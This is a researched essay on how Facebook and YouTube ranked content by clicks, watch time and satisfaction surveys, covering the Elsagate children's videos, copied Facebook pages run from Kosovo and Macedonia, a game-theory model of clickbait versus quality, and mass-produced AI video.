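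The two results don't have equal support. The one-month figures come from a 2019 internal document, while the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The group also lacked several quality signals, so clickbait alone may not explain the later loss.

On the other hand, the holdout probably understates what would have happened if Facebook had dropped the demotions for everyone, because publishers would then have had a reason to write more clickbait.

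### Curiosity and deception

Pariser had a reasonable defence of Upworthy's early headlines. He told Digiday that the site began experimenting with them to draw attention to videos about domestic violence and climate change. A teasing headline arguably does someone a service if it leads them to watch a good video about domestic violence that they would otherwise have skipped. Any headline must give people some reason to read on, and it can make them curious without deceiving them.

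Facebook's two criteria identify different faults. An exaggerated headline overstates what the article contains. A headline that withholds information may be accurate, but it prevents people from deciding beforehand whether the article is worth their time. "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet" fails because it leaves out the name, which is the whole of the news. A headline from Social Media Today announces a Google system for identifying objects in photographs and ends with "here's how it works". It arouses curiosity, but it is good by Facebook's criteria because readers can see what the subject is and what they will learn.

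A classifier that uses only headlines can detect withheld information fairly directly, because the omission is visible in the text, but confirming exaggeration requires comparing the headline with the article or with the facts. Facebook gave the example "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", which misleads because apples are bad only for people who eat too many every day. A phrase filter can only use style as a clue to exaggeration, so it may penalize an honest headline that contains "here's how" and miss a false one written in a sober style. Facebook did not publish error rates with its announcements.

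Time spent after the click helps identify such errors, but like YouTube's watch time, it counts reading that people later regret as a success. The 2014 survey is limited in a different way because it measured a *stated preference*. People said they wanted informative headlines, but many of them presumably clicked on uninformative ones. Neither their clicks nor their survey answers show whether they were glad to have read a particular article.

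### Ordinary headlines and machine-written ones

Features of Upworthy's style have spread to the rest of the press. Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *The evolution of online news headlines*, analysed about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades. About 9 million came from The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times of India and ABC News Australia, and the rest from news sites in 20 countries. Headlines grew longer and more negative, and used more pronouns and question words. Full sentences increasingly replaced short phrases such as "Earthquake in Myanmar" (an example from *Journalism*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the study). On most measures, headlines at both quality newspapers and tabloids moved closer to Upworthy's.

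Nickl and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the drift. The only explanatory variable in their analysis is the year, which stands for many changes, including cheaper publishing, headline testing and the move away from cramped print columns. A longer headline with "you" or "why" in it is also not necessarily misleading. Phrase filters like Facebook's depend on finding words that appear in clickbait but not in other headlines, so as reputable publishers adopt those words, the filters must either miss more clickbait or penalize more honest headlines.

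Facebook's ranking changes reduced the visibility of news in general, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), so publishers now have less to gain from the platform. A language model can now write 25 headlines in seconds, which removes the slowest step in Upworthy's headline-testing routine.

Machine-written headlines still need to be tested on readers. At Upworthy's average click rate, an editor would need about 110,000 viewers per headline to detect a 10% difference reliably, about thirty times as many as its average package received. If an editor tested hundreds of machine-written variants with the same traffic, the headline with the most clicks would win mostly by luck. A publisher could instead train a model on past tests to predict which headline people will click, and Matias notes that Upworthy's archive has already contributed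 to research on generative AI. The publisher would then be optimizing predicted clicks, which are a less direct measure of what readers value than actual clicks.

Language models could also improve detection by comparing a headline with its article to look for exaggeration that a phrase filter cannot detect. Some participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe expected generative AI to make quality labels cheaper and faster to produce, but they did not settle how involved humans should remain in decisions about individual posts.

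## Neural ranking and satisfaction surveys at YouTube, 2013 to 2021

After making watch time its main metric in 2012, YouTube became much better at increasing it. Its engineers replaced older recommendation models with deep neural networks. By late 2017 recommendations drove 70% of watch time, up from 40% in early 2014, according to company figures reported by Arab News. During the same years YouTube began asking viewers what they thought of videos they had watched, and by 2019 its ranking models were predicting satisfaction as well as clicks and viewing time.

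### The billion-hour goal

YouTube had to increase watch time by an average of about 78% a year to reach its goal of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. It was behind schedule when Susan Wojcicki took over in February 2014. Cristos Goodrow, who was responsible for the goal, recalls in *Stretch* that he had promised to resign from Google if YouTube missed the deadline. Wojcicki kept the goal, but she compares it to a religion that left room for almost nothing else and says she feared it could do harm if managed badly.

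She also noticed that daily watch time can grow through more daily viewers or more time per viewer. The goal did not distinguish between the two. YouTube had been doing well on time per viewer, but its research suggested that attracting new viewers offered more growth than "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube".

In 2016 YouTube engineers looked for changes that would increase watch time by as little as 0.2%, and they found around 150. If each had added exactly 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by about 35%. YouTube passed a billion hours a day that October. Goodrow (2017) announced the milestone in *You know what's cool?* as a sign of how much people enjoyed the site's videos, though it measures only time spent watching.

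Bloomberg later reported that YouTube's leaders, intent on raising viewing time and other engagement, could not or would not respond to internal warnings about extreme and misleading videos. In *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, Corby-Tuech treats the goal as a case of Goodhart's law and blames it for drawing young people towards the far right. His evidence is mostly individual stories, which cannot show how much the goal contributed.

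### Choosing candidates from a million videos

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system YouTube used in the goal's final year. One neural network picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and a second network ranked them.

The first network predicted which video a person would watch next. In the published experiments, the candidates were a million videos, each represented by an embedding, a list of 256 numbers adjusted during training. The network averaged the embeddings of up to 50 videos the user had recently watched, did the same for recent searches, and added facts such as region, device and age. Several layers turned these inputs into a list of 256 numbers for the user, and the system retrieved the videos whose embeddings matched that list best.

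The engineers trained this network on views, counting each completed video as a success. YouTube already had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, but views were orders of magnitude more plentiful, and few people had rated the more obscure videos. Covington and colleagues acknowledged that they rarely observed satisfaction directly.

"Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations" (2016) called predicting the next video a "surrogate problem" and reported that a model could become good at it in ways that didn't help users. If someone has just searched for Taylor Swift, the videos they are most likely to watch next are those on the search results page, so a model given the search will predict those. But a homepage that repeats the user's last search performs very badly. YouTube's engineers withheld information from the model, including the order of the user's searches, which improved the recommendations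 even though it made the surrogate problem harder. They reported that the choice of surrogate problem had an outsized effect in live A/B tests but was very difficult to evaluate on stored data.

The engineers also took the same number of training examples from every user, so that a small group of heavy viewers would not dominate the training. They added the age of each example as an input, because the model otherwise favoured videos that had been popular on average over the past few weeks. In A/B tests, adding this input greatly increased the time people spent watching new uploads.

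### Why the learned odds approximate watch time

The second network scored each candidate using hundreds of facts about the video and the user. The most informative described the user's past behaviour with similar videos, such as how many they had watched from the same channel. YouTube often changed the final formula based on A/B tests, but it was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression.

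To predict that time, the engineers modified logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event such as a click. Suppose YouTube shows a video N times to similar viewers, and k of them click. In ordinary logistic regression every showing counts once. In YouTube's version, a showing without a click still counts once, but a showing with a click counts Tᵢ times, where Tᵢ is how long that viewer watched. Training then looks for the value of p that minimizes this loss:

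loss = −(ΣTᵢ) log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when ΣTᵢ / p = (N − k) / (1 − p). Rearranging gives the odds, p divided by 1 − p:

odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

The expected watch time per showing, E[T], is ΣTᵢ / N, and the click rate, P, is k / N. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by N gives:

odds = E[T] / (1 − P) ≈ E[T] × (1 + P)

If few showings lead to a click, P is close to zero and the odds are close to E[T]. The network's last layer outputs the log of the odds, so the system applies the exponential function to estimate watch time.

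The table works this out for two invented videos, with time measured in minutes.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks (k) | 20 | 50 |
| Average minutes watched after a click | 5 | 1 |
| Total minutes (ΣTᵢ) | 100 | 50 |
| Expected minutes per showing (E[T]) | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Learned odds | 100 / 980 = 0.102 | 50 / 950 = 0.053 |

B would rank first by clicks, but A ranks first by expected watch time and by the learned odds. The odds exceed expected watch time by about 2% for A and 5% for B. This error favours videos with high click rates, and at a click rate of 50% the odds would be twice the expected watch time. Covington and colleagues said that few showings in their data led to a click, so the error mattered little.

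YouTube tested the ranking model on pairs of videos from the same page, one that the user had clicked and one they had not. If the model scored the unclicked video higher, YouTube counted the time spent watching the clicked one as mispredicted. Training the model with equal weight on clicked and unclicked videos, as in ordinary logistic regression, raised mispredicted watch time by 4.1%. Wider and deeper networks lowered it, and the best one within YouTube's computing limits had three hidden layers. The new models predicted watch time better, but the tests did not measure whether viewers were happier with what they watched.

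### The test on tabloid videos

YouTube accepted some losses of watch time while it pursued the goal. In the best-known example, it stopped recommending what Goodrow calls trashy, tabloid-style videos, such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. YouTube says it made this change in 2015, when staff noticed such videos on people's homepages.

Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. The early loss was more than twice the size of the 0.2% gains that engineers sought the following year, but YouTube kept the change because it considered the result better for viewers. Goodrow attributed the recovery to people looking for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find. They may also have returned to the site more often, but he gave no figures for daily viewers to check this.

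Goodrow gives the early loss in *Stretch*, but not the size of the later gain. His 2021 post leaves out the loss and says that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with when there were no limits on such videos. Cunningham and colleagues say the comparison used a holdout, a word Goodrow does not use. If the comparison was instead with an earlier period, an autumn recovery could be mistaken for an effect of the ranking. *Stretch* refers to watch time "in this group", which suggests a proper experiment.

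Tabloid videos may have been reducing watch time, the metric that seemed to justify recommending them. If so, watch time over a few weeks and over a few months were different proxies, and the longer one agreed better with the engineers' judgement of what viewers wanted.

The demotion relied on software that employees called the "trashy video classifier", according to The Star's *Google's secret trashy video AI cleans up YouTube homepage* (2019). ICT Business' *Google's Secret AI Cleans Up YouTube Homepage* adds that the classifier used viewers' reports of misleading or sensational videos, along with likes, dislikes and how long audiences kept watching. It also reports that money was part of the motive and that, according to current and former employees, YouTube had taken such problems seriously only when revenue was at stake or, in the case of terrorist videos, under outside pressure.

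### Asking viewers what they thought

YouTube can demote types of video that staff have already decided are bad, but doing so does not show whether a particular person was glad to have spent an evening on make-up tutorials. Jim McFadden, who had built the earlier recommendation system, said he became interested in this problem after watching a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was really good, but YouTube's data did not record how much he had liked it.

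In January 2017 YouTube introduced a feature that predicted which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. It drew on an ongoing survey of nearly 10% of users. In one version, users rated a video they had watched in the past week on a five-point scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". YouTube also gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people use those buttons for different reasons.

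By 2021 YouTube was asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It then asked viewers who gave one or two stars why they had rated the video so low, and viewers who gave four or five what had been good about it, for example whether it was inspirational or meaningful. YouTube counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as *valued watch time*.

The new metric reverses the order of two of the boxing videos in the earlier example. The fight had 60 minutes of viewing and the regrettable gossip had 150. Suppose viewers would give four or five stars to 80% of the time spent on the fight, but to only 20% of the time spent on the gossip. The fight then has 48 valued minutes and the gossip has 30. However, the metric only partly resolves the objection that Google Search staff raised when Goodrow gave them his bow-tie example. A perfect one-minute lesson still counts as one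 valued minute, while a ten-minute video that just reaches four stars counts as ten.

YouTube has no survey answers for most of the videos people watch, so it trained a model on the answers it did receive to predict how other viewers would have responded. To check the model, it withheld some answers from training and compared them with the predictions, but its post gives no accuracy figure. The system also adjusted how it used other signals for each person. For example, shares are a poor sign of enjoyment for someone who shares every video, including those they rate one star.

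YouTube recognized from the start that viewers could give high satisfaction ratings to misinformation. If a viewer called a video about a faked moon landing one of the best of the week, the system would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow said he would have loved the ratings to push such videos down, but "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things".

Devoted fans also tend to rate their favourite channels highly, as the researcher Becca Lewis pointed out to Bergen and Shaw (2019) in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*. Recent videos from Red Ice TV, which critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 likes for every dislike. People can also organize against a video. Many viewers disliked YouTube's 2018 year-in-review video to protest the company's policies, so their ratings reflected more than their opinion of the video.

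### When satisfaction entered the ranking

YouTube's staff have given different dates for the turn to satisfaction.

| Date | Where the date comes from | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "As early as 2015" | Wojcicki in *Stretch* | YouTube began to factor satisfaction into recommendations, using questions to users, likes and dislikes |
| 2016 | A spokeswoman, to Bergen and Shaw | YouTube changed the recommendation algorithm to "focus on satisfaction" |
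| January 2017 | McFadden and Goodrow's interview, in Arab News | A new feature predicted answers from a large survey |

These dates may all be right if YouTube started with small experiments and expanded them. Covington and colleagues' paper supports a gradual change, because the 2016 ranking it describes was still based mainly on expected watch time. The dates also refer to changes in the ranking formula, while the company's main goal remained a billion hours until October 2016. In late 2017, Arab News still described maximizing viewing time as YouTube's chief goal.

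In the post *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube*, YouTube says that "a few years ago" it responded to clickbait by focusing on satisfaction "instead of views". This leaves out the years when YouTube had replaced views with watch time.

### Predicting engagement and satisfaction separately

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest technical account of how satisfaction affects the ranking. It covers the videos YouTube suggests while someone is watching another, and starts from the gap between what users do and how much they benefit. A person may click on a video and not like it, or watch one only because it was at the top of the list.

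The system predicted several behaviours for each of a few hundred candidates. Engineers grouped these into engagement objectives, which included clicks and time spent, and satisfaction objectives, which included likes, dismissals and ratings. They combined the predictions using "weighted multiplication", setting the weights by hand to get the best results on both groups.

The exact formula is not public, but weights in a product usually act as exponents. If the score is predicted minutes watched times predicted stars, a video with 10 minutes and 2 stars scores 20, and one with 6 minutes and 4 stars scores 24. If engineers square the minutes, the scores become 200 and 144, and the first video ranks higher. The choice of formula depends on how much satisfaction YouTube is willing to give up for watch time, so engineers cannot settle it by improving the predictions.

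When one network predicts such different things, the predictions usually share the same lower layers, which can make them less accurate if the tasks have little in common. Zhao and colleagues added several small sub-networks, called experts, above a shared layer. For each prediction, a separate gating network gave every expert a weight, with the weights adding up to one, so predictions of clicks and ratings could rely on different experts. The satisfaction tasks tended to use a small group of experts heavily, while some engagement tasks shared several.

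The team tested the design on YouTube's users. The table shows the changes relative to the smaller network without experts. Size is the number of multiplications needed for a prediction, engagement is time spent on recommended videos, and satisfaction comes from survey ratings.

| Model | Size (millions) | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers only | 6.1 | +0.10% | +1.89% |
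| 4 experts | 3.7 | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| 8 experts | 6.1 | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Every stronger model improved both measures, so better prediction does not always increase engagement at the expense of satisfaction. But this was a favourable case, because YouTube trained the models to predict signs of satisfaction and tuned them using survey results. The last column therefore measures success on one of the system's own targets and is not an independent check on whether people were better off. Zhao and colleagues also did not report margins of error or how long the tests ran.

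The engineers then addressed position bias, the tendency to click on whatever is near the top of a list. A model trained on those clicks may learn to score the top videos higher, which puts them at the top again and brings them more clicks. To break this loop, the engineers added a small side network that received only inputs such as a video's position and the type of device. During training, they added its output to the main network's prediction so that the side network could account for clicks due to position. When making recommendations, the system treated the position as unknown. This raised engagement by 0.24%, while giving the position to the main network as another input lowered it by 0.07%. The paper does not report how the change affected satisfaction.

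Google researchers also developed recommenders that used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), Minmin Chen and colleagues treated each YouTube recommendation as an action and based its reward partly on what the user did later. Their training data came from older recommenders, which had shown some videos far more often than others, so they reweighted the records to compensate. Such a system can favour a video because of what it leads people to watch afterwards, but its designers still have to choose which later behaviour to reward.

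### "Quality watch time"

Even with satisfaction in its ranking formula, YouTube was still working out how to judge its own success. In April 2019, Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced two new internal metrics in the previous two years. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones.

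According to people familiar with the plans, these metrics influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators as well as recommendations. But YouTube was still deciding how to define quality. It declined to comment on the metrics or to say whether it had abandoned watch time.

Valued watch time depends on what each viewer thinks of a video, while quality watch time, as Bergen and Shaw describe it, would also reflect what advertisers and the public found acceptable. Software could not judge that alone. Reza Zadeh, who ran a video-analysis company, said in 2019 that software could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to identify the ones that denied the landing had happened. YouTube used human reviewers to make such distinctions.

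### Satisfaction as the stated aim

By September 2021 Goodrow, who had argued for watch time ten years earlier, was describing YouTube's priorities differently. When a user asked him whether it was better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one, he said it depended on which video the viewer was likely to find more satisfying, and that satisfaction was the system's most important aim "after responsibility" (Tubefilter, 2021). Putting responsibility first meant YouTube could demote videos that viewers rated highly, as it had done since 2019 with borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules.

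For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, volunteers flagged 3,362 videos that they regretted watching between July 2020 and May 2021. YouTube had recommended the video in 71% of the reports, and Mozilla concluded that the algorithm was the problem. But YouTube had said in 2017 that recommendations drove 70% of watch time, so the 71% figure alone does not show that recommended videos were worse than others. The volunteers were also not a random sample of viewers.

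YouTube still describes satisfaction in much the same way. In a 2025 interview, Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, said the company wanted to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending" and used likes, dislikes and surveys to find out (Search Engine Journal, *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025*, 2025). In mid-2026 YouTube's help pages listed surveys among the signals for recommendations, along with "not interested" and "don't recommend channel", but did not give the weight of each.

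The prediction models have meanwhile become more powerful. Beaupré said YouTube now uses large language models to understand what a video is like as well as who tends to watch it. A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2025) explains how engineers adapted Google's Gemini model for this purpose. In one stage of training, they hide a video in a sequence that someone watched and have the model predict the missing one. Like the next-video task of 2016, this trains the model to predict what people watch, so information about whether they were glad to have watched it has to come from another source.

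## Creators adapting to recommendation, and the Elsagate videos of 2017

YouTube's engineers trained their networks to choose among videos that people had already uploaded. But creators also watch their numbers, learn what the system recommends, and make more of it, so they are optimizing the same metric from outside the company. Upworthy's editors did this with headlines, and some European political parties later changed their tone to suit Facebook's feed. The most notorious case on YouTube is "Elsagate", the name people gave in 2017 to the many disturbing videos made for small children.

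### From one popular video to millions of copies

*Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, a November 2017 essay by the writer and artist James Bridle, describes how children's videos multiplied on YouTube, with enough examples to follow the process step by step.

1. YouTube ranks videos largely by how long it expects people to watch, and its player starts the next one automatically.
2. Creators see which videos do well, because view counts are public, and advertising turns views into income. One channel that did little but unwrap toy eggs had collected almost 6 billion views.
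3. Other creators copy the successful format and add its name to their titles, so that their videos turn up in the same searches and beside the same videos.
4. The supply changes. Bridle counted at least 17 million versions of a nursery rhyme called "Finger Family".
5. YouTube retrains its models on what people watch from this new supply, and the next round begins.

Creators' videos can adapt to the ranking even if nobody understands it, because channels that happen to find a successful formula earn money and continue, while those that don't will probably stop.

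Over many rounds of copying, the formats merge. Bridle found a video whose title began "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs Kids Learn Colors". In it, the heads of characters from *Aladdin* drift between bodies to the Finger Family song, and a girl from a different film cries whenever head and body don't match. Bridle guessed that "wrong heads" began as a harmless joke that made children laugh, and that other channels then combined it with whatever else was popular.

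Professional performers adapted too. Bounce Patrol, an Australian group with almost two million subscribers, released about one video a week, including versions of the Finger Family song about Halloween, farm animals, safari animals and Batman. Bridle wrote, "Even if you're a human, you have to end up impersonating the machine". There was nothing wrong with Bounce Patrol's videos, and toddlers who like a song may be glad of more versions of it. The loop does harm when what holds children's attention is bad for them.

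### What the videos showed

The Elsagate videos put characters such as Spider-Man, Peppa Pig and Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* in scenes with violence, injections or sexual suggestion. Some were cartoons, and others showed adults in costume. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) notes that the thumbnails were usually innocent, which misled parents as well as children.

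The New York Times brought the videos to wide attention in early November 2017. NPR (2017) relates one of its examples, in which a mother found her three-year-old watching a video where a vehicle smashed into a light pole and characters from the cartoon *PAW Patrol* died. The boy was using the YouTube Kids app, which YouTube had built to be safer for children.

Bridle's essay appeared two days later and argued that better filters would not solve the problem. It describes an imitation of an episode in which Peppa Pig visits a kindly dentist. In the copy she is more or less tortured, then turns into a series of Iron Man robots and performs a dance from the "learn colours" genre. The torture looks like malicious parody, but the rest looks automatically assembled from stock parts, and Bridle could not tell which kind of video it was. In Bridle's account, a site that pays for views and lets anyone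 use characters that parents trust will fill with such videos, even if few of their makers mean to frighten anyone.

The essay rests on examples that Bridle came across, so it can't show how common the worst videos were.

### Who made them, and how children found them

Journalists identified only a few of the producers. The New York Times traced a channel called Super Zeus TV to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City, where a man said about 100 people worked on the videos. A creator of Webs and Tiaras, one of the largest costume channels, told Tubefilter that it was a project among friends in Canada. Toy Freaks, which had more than 8 million subscribers, belonged to an American father who filmed his daughters, often while they were frightened or crying.

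At least part of this output was therefore cheap human work rather than software output. Bridle thought that many other channels used automation and that many of the views came from bots, but had no way to measure either. The creator of Webs and Tiaras denied using bots. The most likely motive for most of the makers is advertising income, though trolls were also involved.

It is also unclear how much of the audience came through recommendation, because the public view counts do not separate views from recommendations and views from search. Bridle found the "wrong heads" video, from a channel with 170 subscribers, near the top of search results.

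The best measurement comes from Papadamou and colleagues, who were still collecting data in November 2018, a year after the scandal. They trained a classifier on 4,797 hand-labelled videos. It classified 1.1% of 233,337 Elsagate-related videos as inappropriate for toddlers, along with 0.5% of 154,957 other children's videos. The classifier was 84.3% accurate in tests, so these small percentages are rough.

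Papadamou and colleagues then simulated a toddler who starts from a search such as "Peppa Pig" and clicks on suggested videos at random. The chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten clicks was 3.5%. A child who did this every day would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching one within a month, if each day's chance were independent. Real children do not click at random, and the simulation covered YouTube's main site, not YouTube Kids, so the true risk could have been higher or lower.

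YouTube's measures of satisfaction also worked poorly for toddlers. A frightened toddler who keeps watching adds as much watch time as a happy one, and toddlers do not answer surveys. The disturbing videos that Papadamou and colleagues examined had hundreds of thousands of views and more likes than dislikes.

### Removals and advertising

In June 2017, before the articles appeared, YouTube said it would remove advertisements from videos that showed children's characters behaving violently or offensively. By November it had removed them from 3 million videos. Removing advertisements takes away a video's income but leaves the video on the site, where the system can still recommend it. Montgomery reports in *YouTube Has Deleted Hundreds Of Thousands Of Disturbing Kids' Videos* that a video producer had also complained to the company about the genre by September.

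After the press coverage, YouTube began removing many more videos. The table's first row comes from Wright's *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* (2017), the second from Montgomery, and the third from Wojcicki's *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*.

| Announcement | Removals | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2017 | Over 50 channels in a week, and thousands of videos | Advertisements off another 500,000 videos; adults-only limit on mature videos with family characters |
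| 27 November 2017 | Over 270 accounts and 150,000 videos in a week | Advertisements off nearly 2 million videos and over 50,000 channels; comments off on 625,000 videos |
| December 2017 | – | Over 10,000 people across Google to work on harmful content in 2018; stricter criteria for which channels carry advertisements |

These figures cover more than Elsagate. Many of the removed videos showed real children in revealing clothes or in distress, and YouTube closed comments because of sexual remarks about children. The closest figure for Elsagate itself is the 50,000 channels that lost advertising, which YouTube described as "masquerading as family-friendly content".

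Advertisers probably sped up the response considerably. Adidas, Mars and Hewlett-Packard paused their spending that month, the second time in a year that large companies had done so.

YouTube had removed only 20.5% of the videos that Papadamou and colleagues had labelled disturbing, and the videos had been online for an average of 942 days. The 20.5% figure understates YouTube's removals, because the sample could not include videos deleted before data collection began.

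In June 2019, YouTube reported removing more than 800,000 videos under its child safety rules in the first quarter of that year, most of them before they had ten views. Removing a video that early keeps it from succeeding and attracting imitators. The company also tried to improve the supply of children's programmes with a three-year, $100 million fund for original work. By October 2021, according to Manila Bulletin's *Find out how YouTube protects kids and families* (2021), YouTube summed up its approach as removing harmful videos, raising authoritative ones, reducing borderline ones and rewarding trusted creators.

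Some creators moved to new characters. In March 2021, Wired found dozens of grotesque animations aimed at fans of the games *Minecraft* and *Among Us*. It did not consider this a repeat of Elsagate, because the videos were not on YouTube Kids and much of the shocking content was in the thumbnails.

### Facebook pages run from Kosovo and Macedonia

Creators can also skip experimentation and copy whatever has already succeeded. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook, documented this in an internal report in October 2019, which MIT Technology Review published two years later. According to a summary by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021), people in Kosovo and Macedonia were running about 15,000 Facebook pages with mostly American audiences.

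Many of these pages addressed Americans as members of a religious or ethnic group. According to Sydney Business Insights, the pages made up all of the top 15 for Christian Americans, 10 of the top 15 for Black Americans, and 4 of the top 12 for Native Americans. Together they reached 140 million American users a month. Cunningham and colleagues report that the main tactic was to repost copied content that had already drawn high engagement. A ranking model that learns from past engagement tends to predict that a copy of a popular post will also be popular, so the operators didn't need to know about Christian or Black American life.

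Three-quarters of the people these pages reached had never followed any of them. An article published by the Social Science Research Council attributes this to Facebook's recommendations, though friends sharing the posts may account for some of it. Money was a likely motive here as well. MIT Technology Review reported that clickbait publishers in Myanmar could earn thousands of dollars a month in advertising payments from Facebook, ten times the average salary there.

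Facebook received the report in 2019. Allen left the company the same month, partly because he felt its leaders had ignored his research. When MIT Technology Review checked its story in 2021, five of the pages were still active.

### A model of clickbait and quality

Game theory offers a way to work out what creators will make when tricks and honest effort both raise engagement. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study a contest between two or more creators who each make one item. A creator chooses how much quality to put in, q, and how much gaming, g, which stands for clickbait, outrage and similar tricks. In their simplest example:

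engagement = q + g

user's benefit = q − g/t + α

creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of an item made with no effort, and γ, which is always below 1, is the cost of gaming relative to the cost of quality. The user refuses any item whose benefit is negative. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among the rest. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows the item and incurs the cost of making it either way.

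Suppose there are two creators, t and α are both 1, and gaming takes no effort (γ = 0). A creator whose item has quality q can add gaming up to q + 1 before the user refuses the item. Adding less would only reduce the item's chance of being shown, so both creators go to the limit, where the user's benefit is zero.

The creators then compete on quality. If one always chose the same q, the other could win by choosing slightly more, so in equilibrium each picks q uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A creator who spends q beats the other with probability q, so the expected profit is q − q = 0 for every q, and neither gains by changing.

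If the platform instead picks at random among acceptable items, effort no longer helps, so both creators make the plainest item possible and the user's benefit is 1. A third rule ranks by quality alone, which removes any reason to use tricks. The table shows the averages for the item the user sees.

| Ranking rule | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
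| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Engagement ranking leads creators to produce as much quality as the ideal rule does, but their tricks cancel all of that quality's value to users. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random choice when all users have the same tolerance for tricks and value an item made without effort (α above zero). If α is zero or negative, users get no value from either engagement ranking or random choice. When users differ in tolerance, either one can be better for them.

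Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality when users fall into many groups with very different tolerances. Each creator then aims at one group and can expect to win only a small share of users, so they invest little. If all users are alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

Less intuitively, making tricks more expensive lowers the quality people see, because creators spend more of their budget on tricks. If gaming costs half as much as quality in the example above, average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore raise quality by publishing their formulas, as Twitter did, so that creators spend less effort working out how to game them. But this higher quality doesn't make users better off. Their benefit in the example is about 0.08 when gaming is costly and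 zero when it is free.

The model also predicts that quality and tricks will rise together, since users put up with tricks only in items that are otherwise good. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on tweets that 1,730 people had rated for how angry the author seemed, using likes to measure quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, because likes are a form of engagement and anger may attract them directly.

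The model's most important assumption for Elsagate is that users can judge an item and refuse it, which keeps their benefit from falling below zero. A two-year-old in front of an autoplaying tablet may not refuse anything, so nothing in the model would limit how bad the videos could get. The random rule may also perform worse in practice than in the model, because real platforms receive a lot of spam that leaves users worse off.

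Other models of competing creators reach milder conclusions, mostly because they assume that whatever wins a recommendation is also good for the user. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) found that always recommending the best match can leave creators with no stable choice of what to make, and proposed a rule that spreads recommendations more evenly. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) showed that whether creators specialize or all make similar things depends on how varied users' tastes are and how quickly costs rise. Yao and colleagues (2023) showed that users lose only a limited share of the possible benefit when creators compete and platforms recommend the most relevant items, but this result does not carry over to a metric that creators can raise with tricks.

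### Mass-produced AI video

Generative AI has made step four of the loop much cheaper. In late 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing examined 15,000 channels, taking the 100 most popular from each of many countries. Dömös (2026) reports in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* that 278 of them posted only AI-generated videos. Together these channels had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and Kapwing estimated that they earned about $117 million a year, or roughly $420,000 each.

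Kapwing also found that more than 20% of what YouTube showed new viewers was "AI slop", low-quality AI-generated video made mainly to get views. New viewers have no watch history to guide recommendations, so the share may be lower for long-time viewers.

There is less evidence about children. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) collected AI-generated children's videos from real platforms and sorted their risks into 6 categories and 26 finer labels to test automatic reviewers. It shows that such videos are in circulation and carry varied risks, but it does not measure how often children watch them. Some viewers already think the AI-generated videos are worse than the Elsagate ones. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) analysed online discussions in which one person reluctantly agreed that Elsagate had shown "artistry and effort" by comparison.

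YouTube has removed some of the largest AI slop channels. Of the 100 most-subscribed on Kapwing's list, 16 have disappeared or lost all their videos, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTube cracks down, deletes 4.7b views of AI spam videos*. Together, the 16 had 4.7 billion views and more than 35 million subscribers.

In July 2026 YouTube tightened its rules on advertising income. A channel can no longer earn from advertisements if it uploads large amounts of repetitive low-quality video, emotionally manipulative video, or video in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*, 2026). YouTube still allows AI-generated videos that follow its rules (McClure, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*, 2026). In December it also stopped paying for AI-generated music.

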